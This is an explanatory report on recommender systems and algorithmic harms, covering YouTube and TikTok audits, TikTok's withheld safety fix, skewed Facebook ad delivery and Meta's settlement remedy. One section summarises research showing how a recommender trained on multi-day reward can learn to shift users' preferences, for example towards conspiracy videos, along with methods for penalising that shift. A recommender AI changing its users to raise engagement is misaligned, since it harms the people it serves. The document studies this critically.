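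The plan is weaker than the switch to chronological defaults that some coverage described, including Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*. Rintoul reports in *Social media laws* that Wells ruled out requiring users to opt in to the algorithm, although most experts would have preferred that requirement, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. The plan also doesn't require the second feed to show the newest posts first. It determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order, as GeekRadar points out in *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026). A platform could apparently still rank friends' posts by predicted engagement, an arrangement that neither experiment tested. EU law, covered in a later section, already requires large platforms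 to offer a feed without profiling.

If the second feed turns out to be chronological, the experiments suggest that existing users who choose it will spend less time on the apps. They should see more from news organisations on X and less incivility on Facebook. It is less clear whether they would also see more misinformation, because the ranked feed's advantage in 2020 depended partly on penalties for false content that Meta has since told its ranking teams to drop. Their political opinions and well-being will probably not change much in the first few months.

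New users might gain more from an unranked feed because, if Gauthier and colleagues are right about follows, someone who never starts on the ranked feed never picks up the accounts it promotes. But their evidence comes from American adults with an average age of about 50, so it is weak evidence about a 16-year-old in Brisbane opening a first Instagram account. The benefit also depends on how many people choose the unranked feed. Only 24% of the American sample had left X's default, though more people would probably switch if they were asked directly at sign-in than if they had to find a tab.

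The Act's wider duty of care may not cover political effects at all. In a September analysis of the draft, UTS (2026) found little to suggest that the draft's focus on harmful content and conduct would extend to risks to democracy or elections.

Platforms do not have to change their Australian feeds yet. The duty of care has a 12-month transition, and the government is still consulting on the rules for which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. GeekRadar gives the maximum penalty for breaching the duty as A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

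## Simulated users on YouTube and TikTok

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the great radicalizer" in The New York Times. She argued that its recommendations "constantly up the stakes", so that someone who starts with ordinary political videos gets more extreme ones at each step. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish this "rabbit hole" from a "filter bubble", where the recommended videos match the viewer's political views without becoming more extreme.

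For a recommender to radicalise viewers, it must recommend increasingly extreme videos, and those videos must change the viewers. Most researchers have studied the videos, often with sock puppets (simulated users), although the theory of why a recommender might radicalise anyone is about the viewers.

### How a recommender could gain by changing its users

Suppose a site shows Mia one video on Monday and one on Tuesday. She watches a cookery video for 10 minutes. She watches a conspiracy video for only 6, but if she sees one on Monday, she will watch another for 18 minutes on Tuesday.

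| Monday | Tuesday | Minutes watched | Minutes by Monday's tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | Cookery | 20 | 20 |
| Cookery | Conspiracy | 16 | 16 |
| Conspiracy | Cookery | 16 | 16 |
| Conspiracy | Conspiracy | 24 | 12 |

A system that maximises each day's viewing separately shows Mia cookery on both days, while one that maximises the two-day total shows her conspiracy videos on both, because Monday's video makes her easier to engage on Tuesday. A reward that covers both days is enough to produce this result, even if the system has no concept of manipulation.

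*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines such a shift as any change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. An obvious safeguard is to reward the system only for immediate results. The paper tests this with a simple game in which one option gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A learner that ignores the future should always take the half point, and under ordinary training the learners nearly always did.

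Adding population-based training often changed that. This method runs many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to give up the half point did better in the next round, so they multiplied. In Mia's case, a company might try 20 versions of its recommender and keep the ones with the most viewing on Tuesday. Versions that happened to show conspiracy videos on Monday would get 18 minutes instead of 10. The company would end up with a recommender that changes its users, although none of the versions takes later viewing into account.

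Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where reading about a topic increases interest in it. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. They tried rotating the copies of the recommender among different groups of users, so that no copy would benefit from the users it had changed. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

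Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a recommender would change users' preferences before it goes live. Their method trains a model on records of what users saw and chose, then uses it to simulate users under the new recommender. It scores what the simulated users watch in three ways: by the preferences they have at the time, by those they started with, and by those they would have developed under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call this last set of preferences "natural".

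Adding the three scores penalises a recommender for changing people. If Mia's tastes would naturally have stayed as they were on Monday, two conspiracy videos score 24 + 12 + 12 = 48 and two cookery videos score 60, so a recommender with this penalty shows her the cookery videos.

The table gives the results for simulated users.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
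|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by leading users to content they would not have valued before. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but few companies would agree, since it was 30% in this comparison and 14% when they trained the recommenders on the learned model of users.

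Neither paper shows that a deployed recommender changes its users' preferences in order to engage them. Krueger and colleagues built the changes in users' interests into their simulation, and Carroll and colleagues designed theirs so that some preferences were easier to exploit than others. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice, although YouTube and Meta had both worked on training recommenders for long-term engagement. A study would have to show both that recommendations changed what people wanted and that the system had come to favour those recommendations because of the change. The YouTube and TikTok studies below do not show this.

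### YouTube's rabbit hole

*Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* concluded that YouTube's recommender can lead people towards problematic content, but that researchers' limited access to the system had weakened their methods. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues' *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) is the largest audit since then. The researchers trained 100,000 sock puppets by having each one watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. They recorded the puppets' homepages, then had each puppet follow YouTube's "up next" recommendation 20 times. They scored each video from −1 (left) to 1 (right) based on the political accounts followed by people who had tweeted it.

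The homepages looked like filter bubbles. The top recommendation was a very-left video for 58% of very-left puppets and a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right ones. But following the recommendations barely made the videos more extreme. Over 20 steps, the average score went from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

Very-right puppets got 37% more very-right recommendations at the end of the trail than at the start. The increase was largest after a single video, at about 70%.

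Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. These rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined, and 36% of puppets received at least one. The lists include socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white nationalist ones, so the 36% includes puppets that were recommended nothing most people would call extremist.

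Sock-puppet audits disagree on which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, and even their centrist puppets got more right-leaning videos than centrist ones in the top homepage slot. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 bots, reached the opposite conclusion. How researchers classify videos may contribute to the disagreement. Liu and colleagues warn that scoring videos by who tweets them may be unreliable when few people tweet them.

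Other researchers have tracked the browsing of real people. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) summarise these panel studies, including one of their own, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. On average, people did not watch more radical content over the months or during a session, and those who watched it on YouTube tended to seek out similar material elsewhere. Liu and colleagues add that viewers often reached political videos through links on other websites, and that viewers of extremist channels tended to be subscribers already.

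Panel data record what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them. Sock puppets capture the recommendations, but they can't show what a person would have watched otherwise. Suppose four in ten of the videos YouTube recommends to a user are highly partisan. If the user would watch six in ten such videos when left alone, the recommendations are not pushing that user towards extremism.

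### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their bots to supply the missing comparison. They took viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history they studied, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed fixed rules:

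- play the "up next" video
- play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage

For each rule-following bot, the researchers subtracted the partisanship of the videos it watched from the partisanship of the videos the real person watched. A positive difference means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied.

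They ran this for 125 histories, 93 heavy in far-right videos and 32 centrist. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right viewing. For the "up next" rule, each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the difference by about 0.003, so 20 extra videos widened it by 0.06, or three-quarters of a standard deviation of video scores. Heavy consumers of far-right videos would have watched more moderate content if they had always followed YouTube's recommendations.

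A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations respond when someone loses interest in the far right. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's watch history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 more videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

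These results are good evidence that YouTube in 2023 did not push the typical viewer towards extremes. They are weak evidence about earlier years, because YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this had cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. They also don't cover viewing on phones, and the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

The subtraction also treats the real person's viewing as a measure of preference, even though that person was already using YouTube and had presumably clicked on some of its recommendations. If those recommendations gave someone a taste for far-right videos in 2020, the method attributes that taste to the person rather than to YouTube. It therefore cannot detect the preference shifts that Krueger and Carroll describe.

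People also don't pick videos at random. If four in ten of the videos someone watches are extreme, a sidebar with one extreme video in ten is more moderate than their viewing, but they may click on that one. A recommender can therefore keep supplying someone with extreme videos even if its recommendations are, on average, no more extreme than what they already watch.

### Changing the recommendations for real people

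To test whether recommendations change opinions, Liu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For a random half of participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the rest, three did.

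The slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos that liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher with slanted lists than with balanced ones, and the share that conservatives chose was 12 points lower. The slanted lists mostly had no detectable effect on attitudes. But in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, they made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

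The experiments could detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, so they would have detected large effects. Moderates' attitudes also shifted depending on whether the opening video was liberal or conservative, by two or three times the smallest effect that each experiment could reliably detect for the lists. Attitudes on these issues could therefore change, even though the lists had no detectable effect on them.

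The difference between the lists was modest. Over four choices, a change of 6 to 12 points is a quarter to half of a video. People with slanted lists watched nearly the same mixture as everyone else, even though Liu and colleagues call their slanted algorithm dramatically more slanted than YouTube's. In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the choice and assigned people to sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Across all four experiments, they found no substantial effect on attitudes.

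The average session in the first three experiments lasted 23 minutes. That is much longer than the exposure in most persuasion experiments, but radicalisation supposedly takes months, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out long-term effects or effects on a small, susceptible group. Slanted lists kept moderates who had started with a liberal video on the site 7.3 minutes longer in one experiment, but shortened the visits of those who had started with a conservative video by 4.9 minutes in another. This suggests that a recommender trained to maximise viewing time would not always learn to slant its recommendations.

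### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok's For You feed is a more natural place to look for a recommender's influence, because users choose less of what they see. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, created 21 accounts a week from 30 April 2024 until the eve of the election. Each account ran on its own phone, with a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia. The accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, except for some in Georgia that skipped these videos to serve as a neutral comparison. They then spent six days watching whatever For You showed.

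The 323 successful runs collected more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models classified the videos by majority vote, using transcripts, which were available for about a quarter of the recommendations. Accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content favourable to the other side than the Republican accounts, most of it attacks on Democrats. The rate of such attacks in Democratic accounts' feeds was 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for attacks on Republicans in Republican accounts' feeds.

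To check whether popularity explained the gap, Ibrahim and colleagues simulated feeds that chose videos by likes, comments, views and follower counts. None of these measures explained it. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the cause is TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

The training videos are one possible explanation. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. Accounts trained on office holders' videos might get different recommendations from accounts trained on independent creators' videos, regardless of party. Repeating the experiment with Republican office holders and independent creators who support Democrats would test this.

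The audit offers little evidence of a rabbit hole. Feeds became more partisan between spring and November, but the researchers started new accounts every week, so this trend reflects the approaching election rather than any one user's feed growing more partisan. Within an account's week, political content jumped after the training day and then declined, although it stayed above the level in the neutral accounts.

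### Drift on TikTok in 2025 and 2026

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, followed individual accounts for longer and included topics other than party politics. They ran 68 accounts that simulated interest in a flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics, with cookery as a neutral topic. On the polarising topics, some accounts simulated support for a position, some opposition to it, and some interest in both sides. The accounts first watched about 25 videos on each of their topics, or about 25 from each side if they followed both. The accounts then used the For You feed for about an hour a day, most for 15 days in September 2025 and four for nine days in January 2026.

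The researchers measured three kinds of drift, meaning gradual change in the mixture of recommended videos:

- from unrelated videos towards anything that interested the account
- between the polarising topic and cookery
- between the two sides of the polarising topic

When accounts started with both cookery and a polarising topic, cookery took over. A further 32 accounts started with only a polarising topic but would still watch and like any cookery video that TikTok showed them. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic saw these totals:

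| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cookery eventually dominated the feed for the first three topics, but for US politics the feed quickly filled with political videos and stayed that way. Accounts interested in one side got mostly videos from that side, in similar numbers for left and right, with no drift towards either.

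Pecher and colleagues interpret the decline of the first three topics as a sign of suppression. They note that vaccination hashtags are about as popular as political ones, so popularity alone does not explain the difference. But the accounts also liked every cookery video they were shown, which helped to push the topics out. A committed flat-earther with no interest in recipes might see very different videos over a fortnight.

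The four accounts from January 2026 engaged equally with left-wing and right-wing politics. By the study's measure, the left-leaning share of the political videos they received rose from about 85% at the start to about 90% at the end. This seems to contradict the 2024 audit, and Pecher and colleagues say it does, though they allow that current events may be responsible. Both results would make sense if attacks on the president's party do well on TikTok, since Democrats held the presidency in 2024 and Republicans held it in January 2026. Neither team tested this explanation, and four accounts are too few to conclude much about TikTok's politics.

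### What simulated users get wrong

These audits rely on accounts that don't behave like people. Haroon and colleagues' puppets watched every training video for exactly 30 seconds and always accepted the next recommendation. Hardly anyone uses YouTube this way, so the results show where the recommendations lead rather than what people actually watch.

Most of the accounts were also new. A recommender with little data on a user may try out a wide range of videos, so a week-old account may get a more varied feed than one that is several years old. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reduced this problem by replaying real users' histories, but only 60 videos at a time in the main experiment.

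Another difficulty is that platforms try to detect simulated users. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 runs to get 323 successful ones, and their study ended after TikTok strengthened its defences against bots on 11 November 2024. If TikTok catches some kinds of account faster than others, the surviving accounts are unrepresentative. TikTok banned none of Pecher and colleagues' accounts, but a platform could also recognise a bot and quietly treat it differently.

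In Pecher and colleagues' audit, GPT-4.1 used each video's description and audio transcript to decide whether it matched the account's interests. In tests, it correctly identified the topic at least 95% of the time and the side the video took at least 90%. This let accounts keep responding to new videos for two weeks, as the agents in the audit of X also did.

GPT-4.1 only sorted the videos. Under a fixed rule, each account watched, liked and bookmarked every match and skipped everything else after a second or two. Real users don't press like on every video about vaccines, and they get bored and change their minds. GPT-4.1 also labelled the videos for the final analysis, so any systematic mistake would affect both how an account behaved and how the researchers scored its feed.

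Better agents could behave more realistically, but they would still have no preferences of their own for a recommender to change. If an agent began to produce flat-earth claims after 700 videos, that would be evidence about the language model but only weak evidence about people.

### TikTok's test on 15 million people

Platforms can test changes on real users instead of simulated ones. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on a confidential TikTok document from March 2023. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop users from getting long runs of harmful content, but withheld the change from 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, for up to a year. According to the report, the company wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", or how much people keep using the app.

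The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's review of the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break its rules, and almost 10% broke them. According to the document, TikTok's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

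One person's history cannot show that the new feed would have saved him. A comparison between the groups could show whether it reduced harm in general, but only TikTok has the data. The test had real people with years of history, random assignment and months of observation, all of which the outside audits lack. With suitable surveys, it could also have measured whether recommendations change what people want.

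Withholding a change from some users is also the standard way to find out whether it works. The objections to this test are its length, its inclusion of minors and the outcome that reportedly mattered. With this many users, detecting an immediate effect would have taken far less than a year. If the standard deviation of daily viewing between people is about equal to the average, a comparison of 15 million users with the other 135 million has a standard error of less than 0.03% of the average, so one day's data would be enough to detect a change of 0.1%. Effects on how many people eventually leave the app take longer to appear, but a much smaller control group would have been enough to study them.

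TikTok told Bloomberg that it continued to "invest significantly in Trust & Safety" and that it removes content that violates its rules. Most of what Nasca saw broke no rules, so removing such content does not address it. In August 2026, two US senators asked the company to publish the full document and explain why minors were in control groups, as Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*.

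New York's attorney general has since added the experiment to a child-safety lawsuit against TikTok. Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* that the company confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests may continue to receive "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. That denial is hard to reconcile with describing the change as a safety measure, because if the change worked, users without it were less safe. If TikTok did not yet know whether it worked, it should have measured harm, regardless of the effect on stickiness.

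## Skewed delivery of housing and job adverts on Facebook

Platforms also use predicted engagement to decide who sees an advert. This matters most for housing, jobs and credit, where US law prohibits discrimination in advertising. An employer can aim a job advert at equal numbers of men and women and still reach an audience that is 90% men. Researchers call this skewed delivery, to distinguish it from discriminatory targeting, where the advertiser chooses whom to exclude.

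### How an auction skews an audience

Whenever Facebook has room for an advert on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the advert. The advert with the highest total value wins. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Facebook choose the bids.

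Leaving aside the quality score, suppose a haulage company bids $1 per click on an advert for drivers. Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click, so the advert is worth 2 cents when shown to a man and 1.5 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival advert is always worth 1.8 cents, only men see the company's advert. In practice the value of the best rival advert varies between auctions, so the skew is less extreme, but a small difference in predicted click rates can still cause a large difference in who sees the advert.

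Competition can skew delivery too. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a company with a small budget will reach mostly men, even if Facebook predicts the same click rate for everybody.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested both explanations by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. When they ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50, men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones.

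The content of the advert had a larger effect on who saw it. With the same budget and target audience, a bodybuilding advert reached over 75% men and a cosmetics advert over 90% women, mostly because of the pictures. The researchers then made some pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. Across the US, adverts with these invisible pictures still reached about 60% men when the subject was stereotypically male, compared with about 45% when it was stereotypically female. Users' reactions to the pictures could not have caused this difference, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the pictures and predicting who would be interested.

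Ali and colleagues also advertised 11 kinds of job to a single audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. Facebook reports the sex of an advert's audience but not its race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to target only white voters in some parts of the state and only Black voters in others. They then inferred viewers' race from their location. The audience for the lumber industry adverts was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor adverts was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

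The share of Black users in the audiences for housing adverts ranged from 51% to over 72%. A comparison advert that linked to Google had an audience similar to the one that was over 72% Black. Relative to that baseline, the housing adverts with nearly even audiences were the skewed ones, because their audiences included a smaller share of Black users.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified lumberjacks. US employment law lets employers advertise with a preference for qualifications that a job requires, so a skew that reflects those qualifications may be legal. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with this defence by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different proportions of women doing them:

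| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% across car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewellery shops) |

The two adverts in each pair ran at the same time with the same target audience, so they faced the same competition and the same mix of people online. If a platform considered only qualifications, both adverts should reach about the same proportion of women. The researchers ran each pair with three audiences on Facebook and three on LinkedIn.

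All nine Facebook runs had a statistically significant skew that matched who already does the jobs. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs did, and it barely passed the threshold. Nine tests of a system with no skew would produce at least one significant result 37% of the time.

The null result for LinkedIn is less certain than the positive one for Facebook. LinkedIn doesn't report the sex of an advert's audience, so the researchers inferred it from location, which LinkedIn withheld for 31% to 44% of the recipients they checked. In one of the driver runs, women made up 49% of the known recipients of the Domino's advert and 54% of those of the Instacart advert. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true gap of nearly 12 points.

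In these runs the researchers had asked each platform to find people likely to act on the advert. They then asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead. The skew shrank but was still significant in at least two of the three runs for each job, so the advertiser's choice of objective cannot explain all of it.

The design rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation for the skew, but not differences in taste. If women click on adverts for Instacart jobs more often than on those for Domino's jobs, Facebook may be predicting their interest correctly. But a woman who would have liked to deliver pizzas is then less likely to see the job because of what other women clicked. Facebook's ranking of friends' posts spreads bias in the same way, by averaging over similar users and posts. Predicting interest like this can suit most users and still be misaligned with what society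 wants from job advertising.

### The settlement with the Justice Department

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta over housing adverts and filed a settlement the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes it as the first US government case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) imposed a penalty of $115,054, then the maximum under the act. It also required Meta to withdraw a tool that let housing advertisers target people similar to their existing customers, and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta denied wrongdoing. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

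VRS works in four steps:

1. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting options and have seen at least one advert of any kind on its platforms in the past 30 days. In practice it measures a sample of about 6,000 of them.
2. Meta calculates each group's share of this audience, weighting users by how many adverts they saw in those 30 days. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race.
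3. Once the advert is running, Meta regularly counts its impressions (the number of times it appears on a screen) by group. It adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, then compares each group's share with its share of the eligible audience.
4. A machine-learning model raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer to narrow the gap. The model receives the latest measurement of the gap and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's sex or race.

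In the haulage example, raising the bid by 25% for women would lift the advert's value from 1.5 to 1.875 cents, enough to beat the rival. The model has to infer from the summary which bids to raise.

Meta estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with their postal area. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to live in a certain area. Someone with that surname in that area is then twice as likely to be Black as white, because 0.4 × 3 is twice 0.6 × 1. Meta assigns a race when the probability passes 50%, so it would count everyone with that surname in that area as Black and be wrong about a third of them.

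### Targets and results

Meta measures the gap for each advert with this formula, where the sum covers all the groups:

variance = ½ × sum of |eligible share − delivered share|

Variance here means the proportion of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the delivered audience to have the same makeup as the eligible audience. The term has a different meaning in statistics. If the eligible audience is half women and the delivered audience is 65% women, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

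The settlement, however, requires these percentages to be based on impressions rather than people. Suppose the eligible audience is 500 women who each saw 300 adverts in the past month and 500 men who each saw 200. The women's eligible share is then 60%, so an advert that delivers 65% of its impressions to women has a variance of only 5 points.

The targets set one percentage of housing adverts that must have a variance within 10 points and another that must have a variance within 5. Guidehouse, a consultancy proposed and paid by Meta and approved by the Justice Department, checks the results. The table shows the targets alongside the figures for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

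| Variance | Target, 300+ impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10 points | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5 points | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, within 10 points | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, within 5 points | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to the decimal place, but Guidehouse used totals that Meta supplied, so the match mainly confirms Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse also tested the procedure on artificial data. The table doesn't include results for similar adverts without VRS, so it can't show how much VRS helped.

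### An outside test

Imana and colleagues made that comparison in their 2025 evaluation by running 36 pairs of identical adverts. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switches VRS on, and left the other unlabelled. Leaving a real housing advert unlabelled would have broken Meta's rules, so they used adverts for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each advert ran for a day with a budget of $20.

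Half the pairs of adverts were used to measure variance by race. All 18 adverts without VRS had a variance above 10 points, while all 18 with VRS were below 10 and 15 of those were below 5. Variance by sex had less room for improvement, since it was already below 5 points for 15 of the 18 adverts without VRS.

Part of this result is circular. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts that had VRS on. Those adverts were bound to be close to their own average. But the researchers also checked how many people from each group Meta had matched to real accounts. The proportions were almost the same as their estimates (for example, 43% Black compared with an estimated 42%), so the improvement on race is probably real.

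VRS also reduced the adverts' average reach, the number of different people who saw an advert, by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both groups (Black and white users, or women and men) saw less of the advert.

These figures come from small, one-day campaigns, and VRS took a few hours to start working, so its effect on a month-long campaign could differ. The two adverts in each pair also had separate audiences, to stop them competing with each other, and may have competed against different adverts from other advertisers. If Meta treats adverts labelled as housing differently in any other way, the measured effect of VRS would include the effect of that treatment.

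Meta also applies VRS to job and credit adverts, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues tested this by labelling the hair advert as each type in turn:

| Label | Black users' share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The voluntary version made little difference, although this test used a single advert on three audiences. Meta does not have to meet the housing-advert targets when it delivers job and credit adverts, and Imana and colleagues recommend that it publish the targets it does use.

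Meta defends VRS mainly by saying that it meets the agreed standard. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) calls the system an important step towards fairness in advertising and reports that the independent reviewer verified its compliance. This defence does not answer the 2025 evaluation, which accepts that VRS reduces variance but objects to its cost and to the standard itself.

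Some of the loss of reach under VRS looks avoidable. Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget equally into four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of cases, the split campaigns reached more people in each group than a single $20 VRS advert. Few advertisers could copy this, because they rarely know the race of the people they target, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers a way to target by race. Meta could split budgets internally, using the estimates it already makes for VRS.

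### What the standard misses

An advert can meet the standard without giving anyone a better chance of seeing it. Suppose half the eligible audience are women, and the advert appears once each to 650 women and 350 men. Showing it to only 350 women would reduce the variance from 15 percentage points to zero, but no more men would see it and 300 fewer women would. Researchers call this levelling down. A rule that total impressions must not fall would prevent it.

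Counting impressions rather than people can also hide unequal delivery. Upturn (2025), a US non-profit, objects that an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equitable. Imana and colleagues make the same point and recommend measuring reach instead.

The targets also count every advert equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues illustrated the possible effect with a sample of almost 33,000 political adverts on Meta's platforms. If Meta left out the largest 19%, the share allowed to exceed 10 points for race, 79% of all impressions would be excluded. They do not claim that Meta does this, and the Justice Department announced that VRS would operate on all housing adverts. The published coverage figures do not separate large campaigns from small ones, so they cannot confirm or rule it out.

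Errors in estimating race can hide a gap. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half white, an advert's actual audience is 65% Black, and the software assigns 20% of each group to the other. The software will record 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59% of the actual audience as Black, so a 15-point gap appears as 9 points and falls within the 10-point limit. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the 50% threshold for assigning race, but accepted the threshold because it is standard practice.

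The privacy noise makes the results harder to check, because it could explain why outside researchers measure a different gap from Meta's. When noise pushes a small count below zero, Meta records it as zero, which can make adverts with few impressions look more balanced than they are. Guidehouse concluded that this did not affect Meta's compliance. Imana and colleagues write that Meta did not tell the reviewer how much noise it added, but Guidehouse reports that an agreement from January 2023 defines the settings.

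The Fair Housing Act also covers religion, disability, family status and national origin, none of which VRS measures directly. For race, the formula uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. An advert could reach many Asian Americans and no Native Americans without affecting the variance, because both groups count as "other". VRS also applies to only a few kinds of advert, and it does not affect how recruiters see the people who apply.

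### After June 2026

The Justice Department told the court, on behalf of both sides, that the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the two sides agreed an extension, the settlement's requirements that Meta run VRS and report to a reviewer ended on that date. It is unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists only five of the reviewer's reports, although Meta had to report every four months.

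The end of the term also releases the government from its promise not to sue Meta under the Fair Housing Act over the same allegations. The act still applies, so a return to skewed delivery could lead to a new case if someone detects it. Repeating the 2025 test would be one way to detect it. The test requires no cooperation from Meta, and its 72 main adverts had a combined budget of $1,440.

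## Fair ranking of job candidates on LinkedIn

Recruiters can find and hire people who never saw the job advert. LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search hundreds of millions of profiles by skills, experience and location, and returns a ranked list. In 2018 LinkedIn added a step that reorders this list so that men and women appear in proportion to their share of the candidates who match the search. It is the best-documented system of its kind in use, because LinkedIn published the algorithm and test results, and outsiders have since audited the search.

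### What a lower rank costs

Recruiters usually start at the top of a list and may never reach the end. A common formula for the exposure of each position is:

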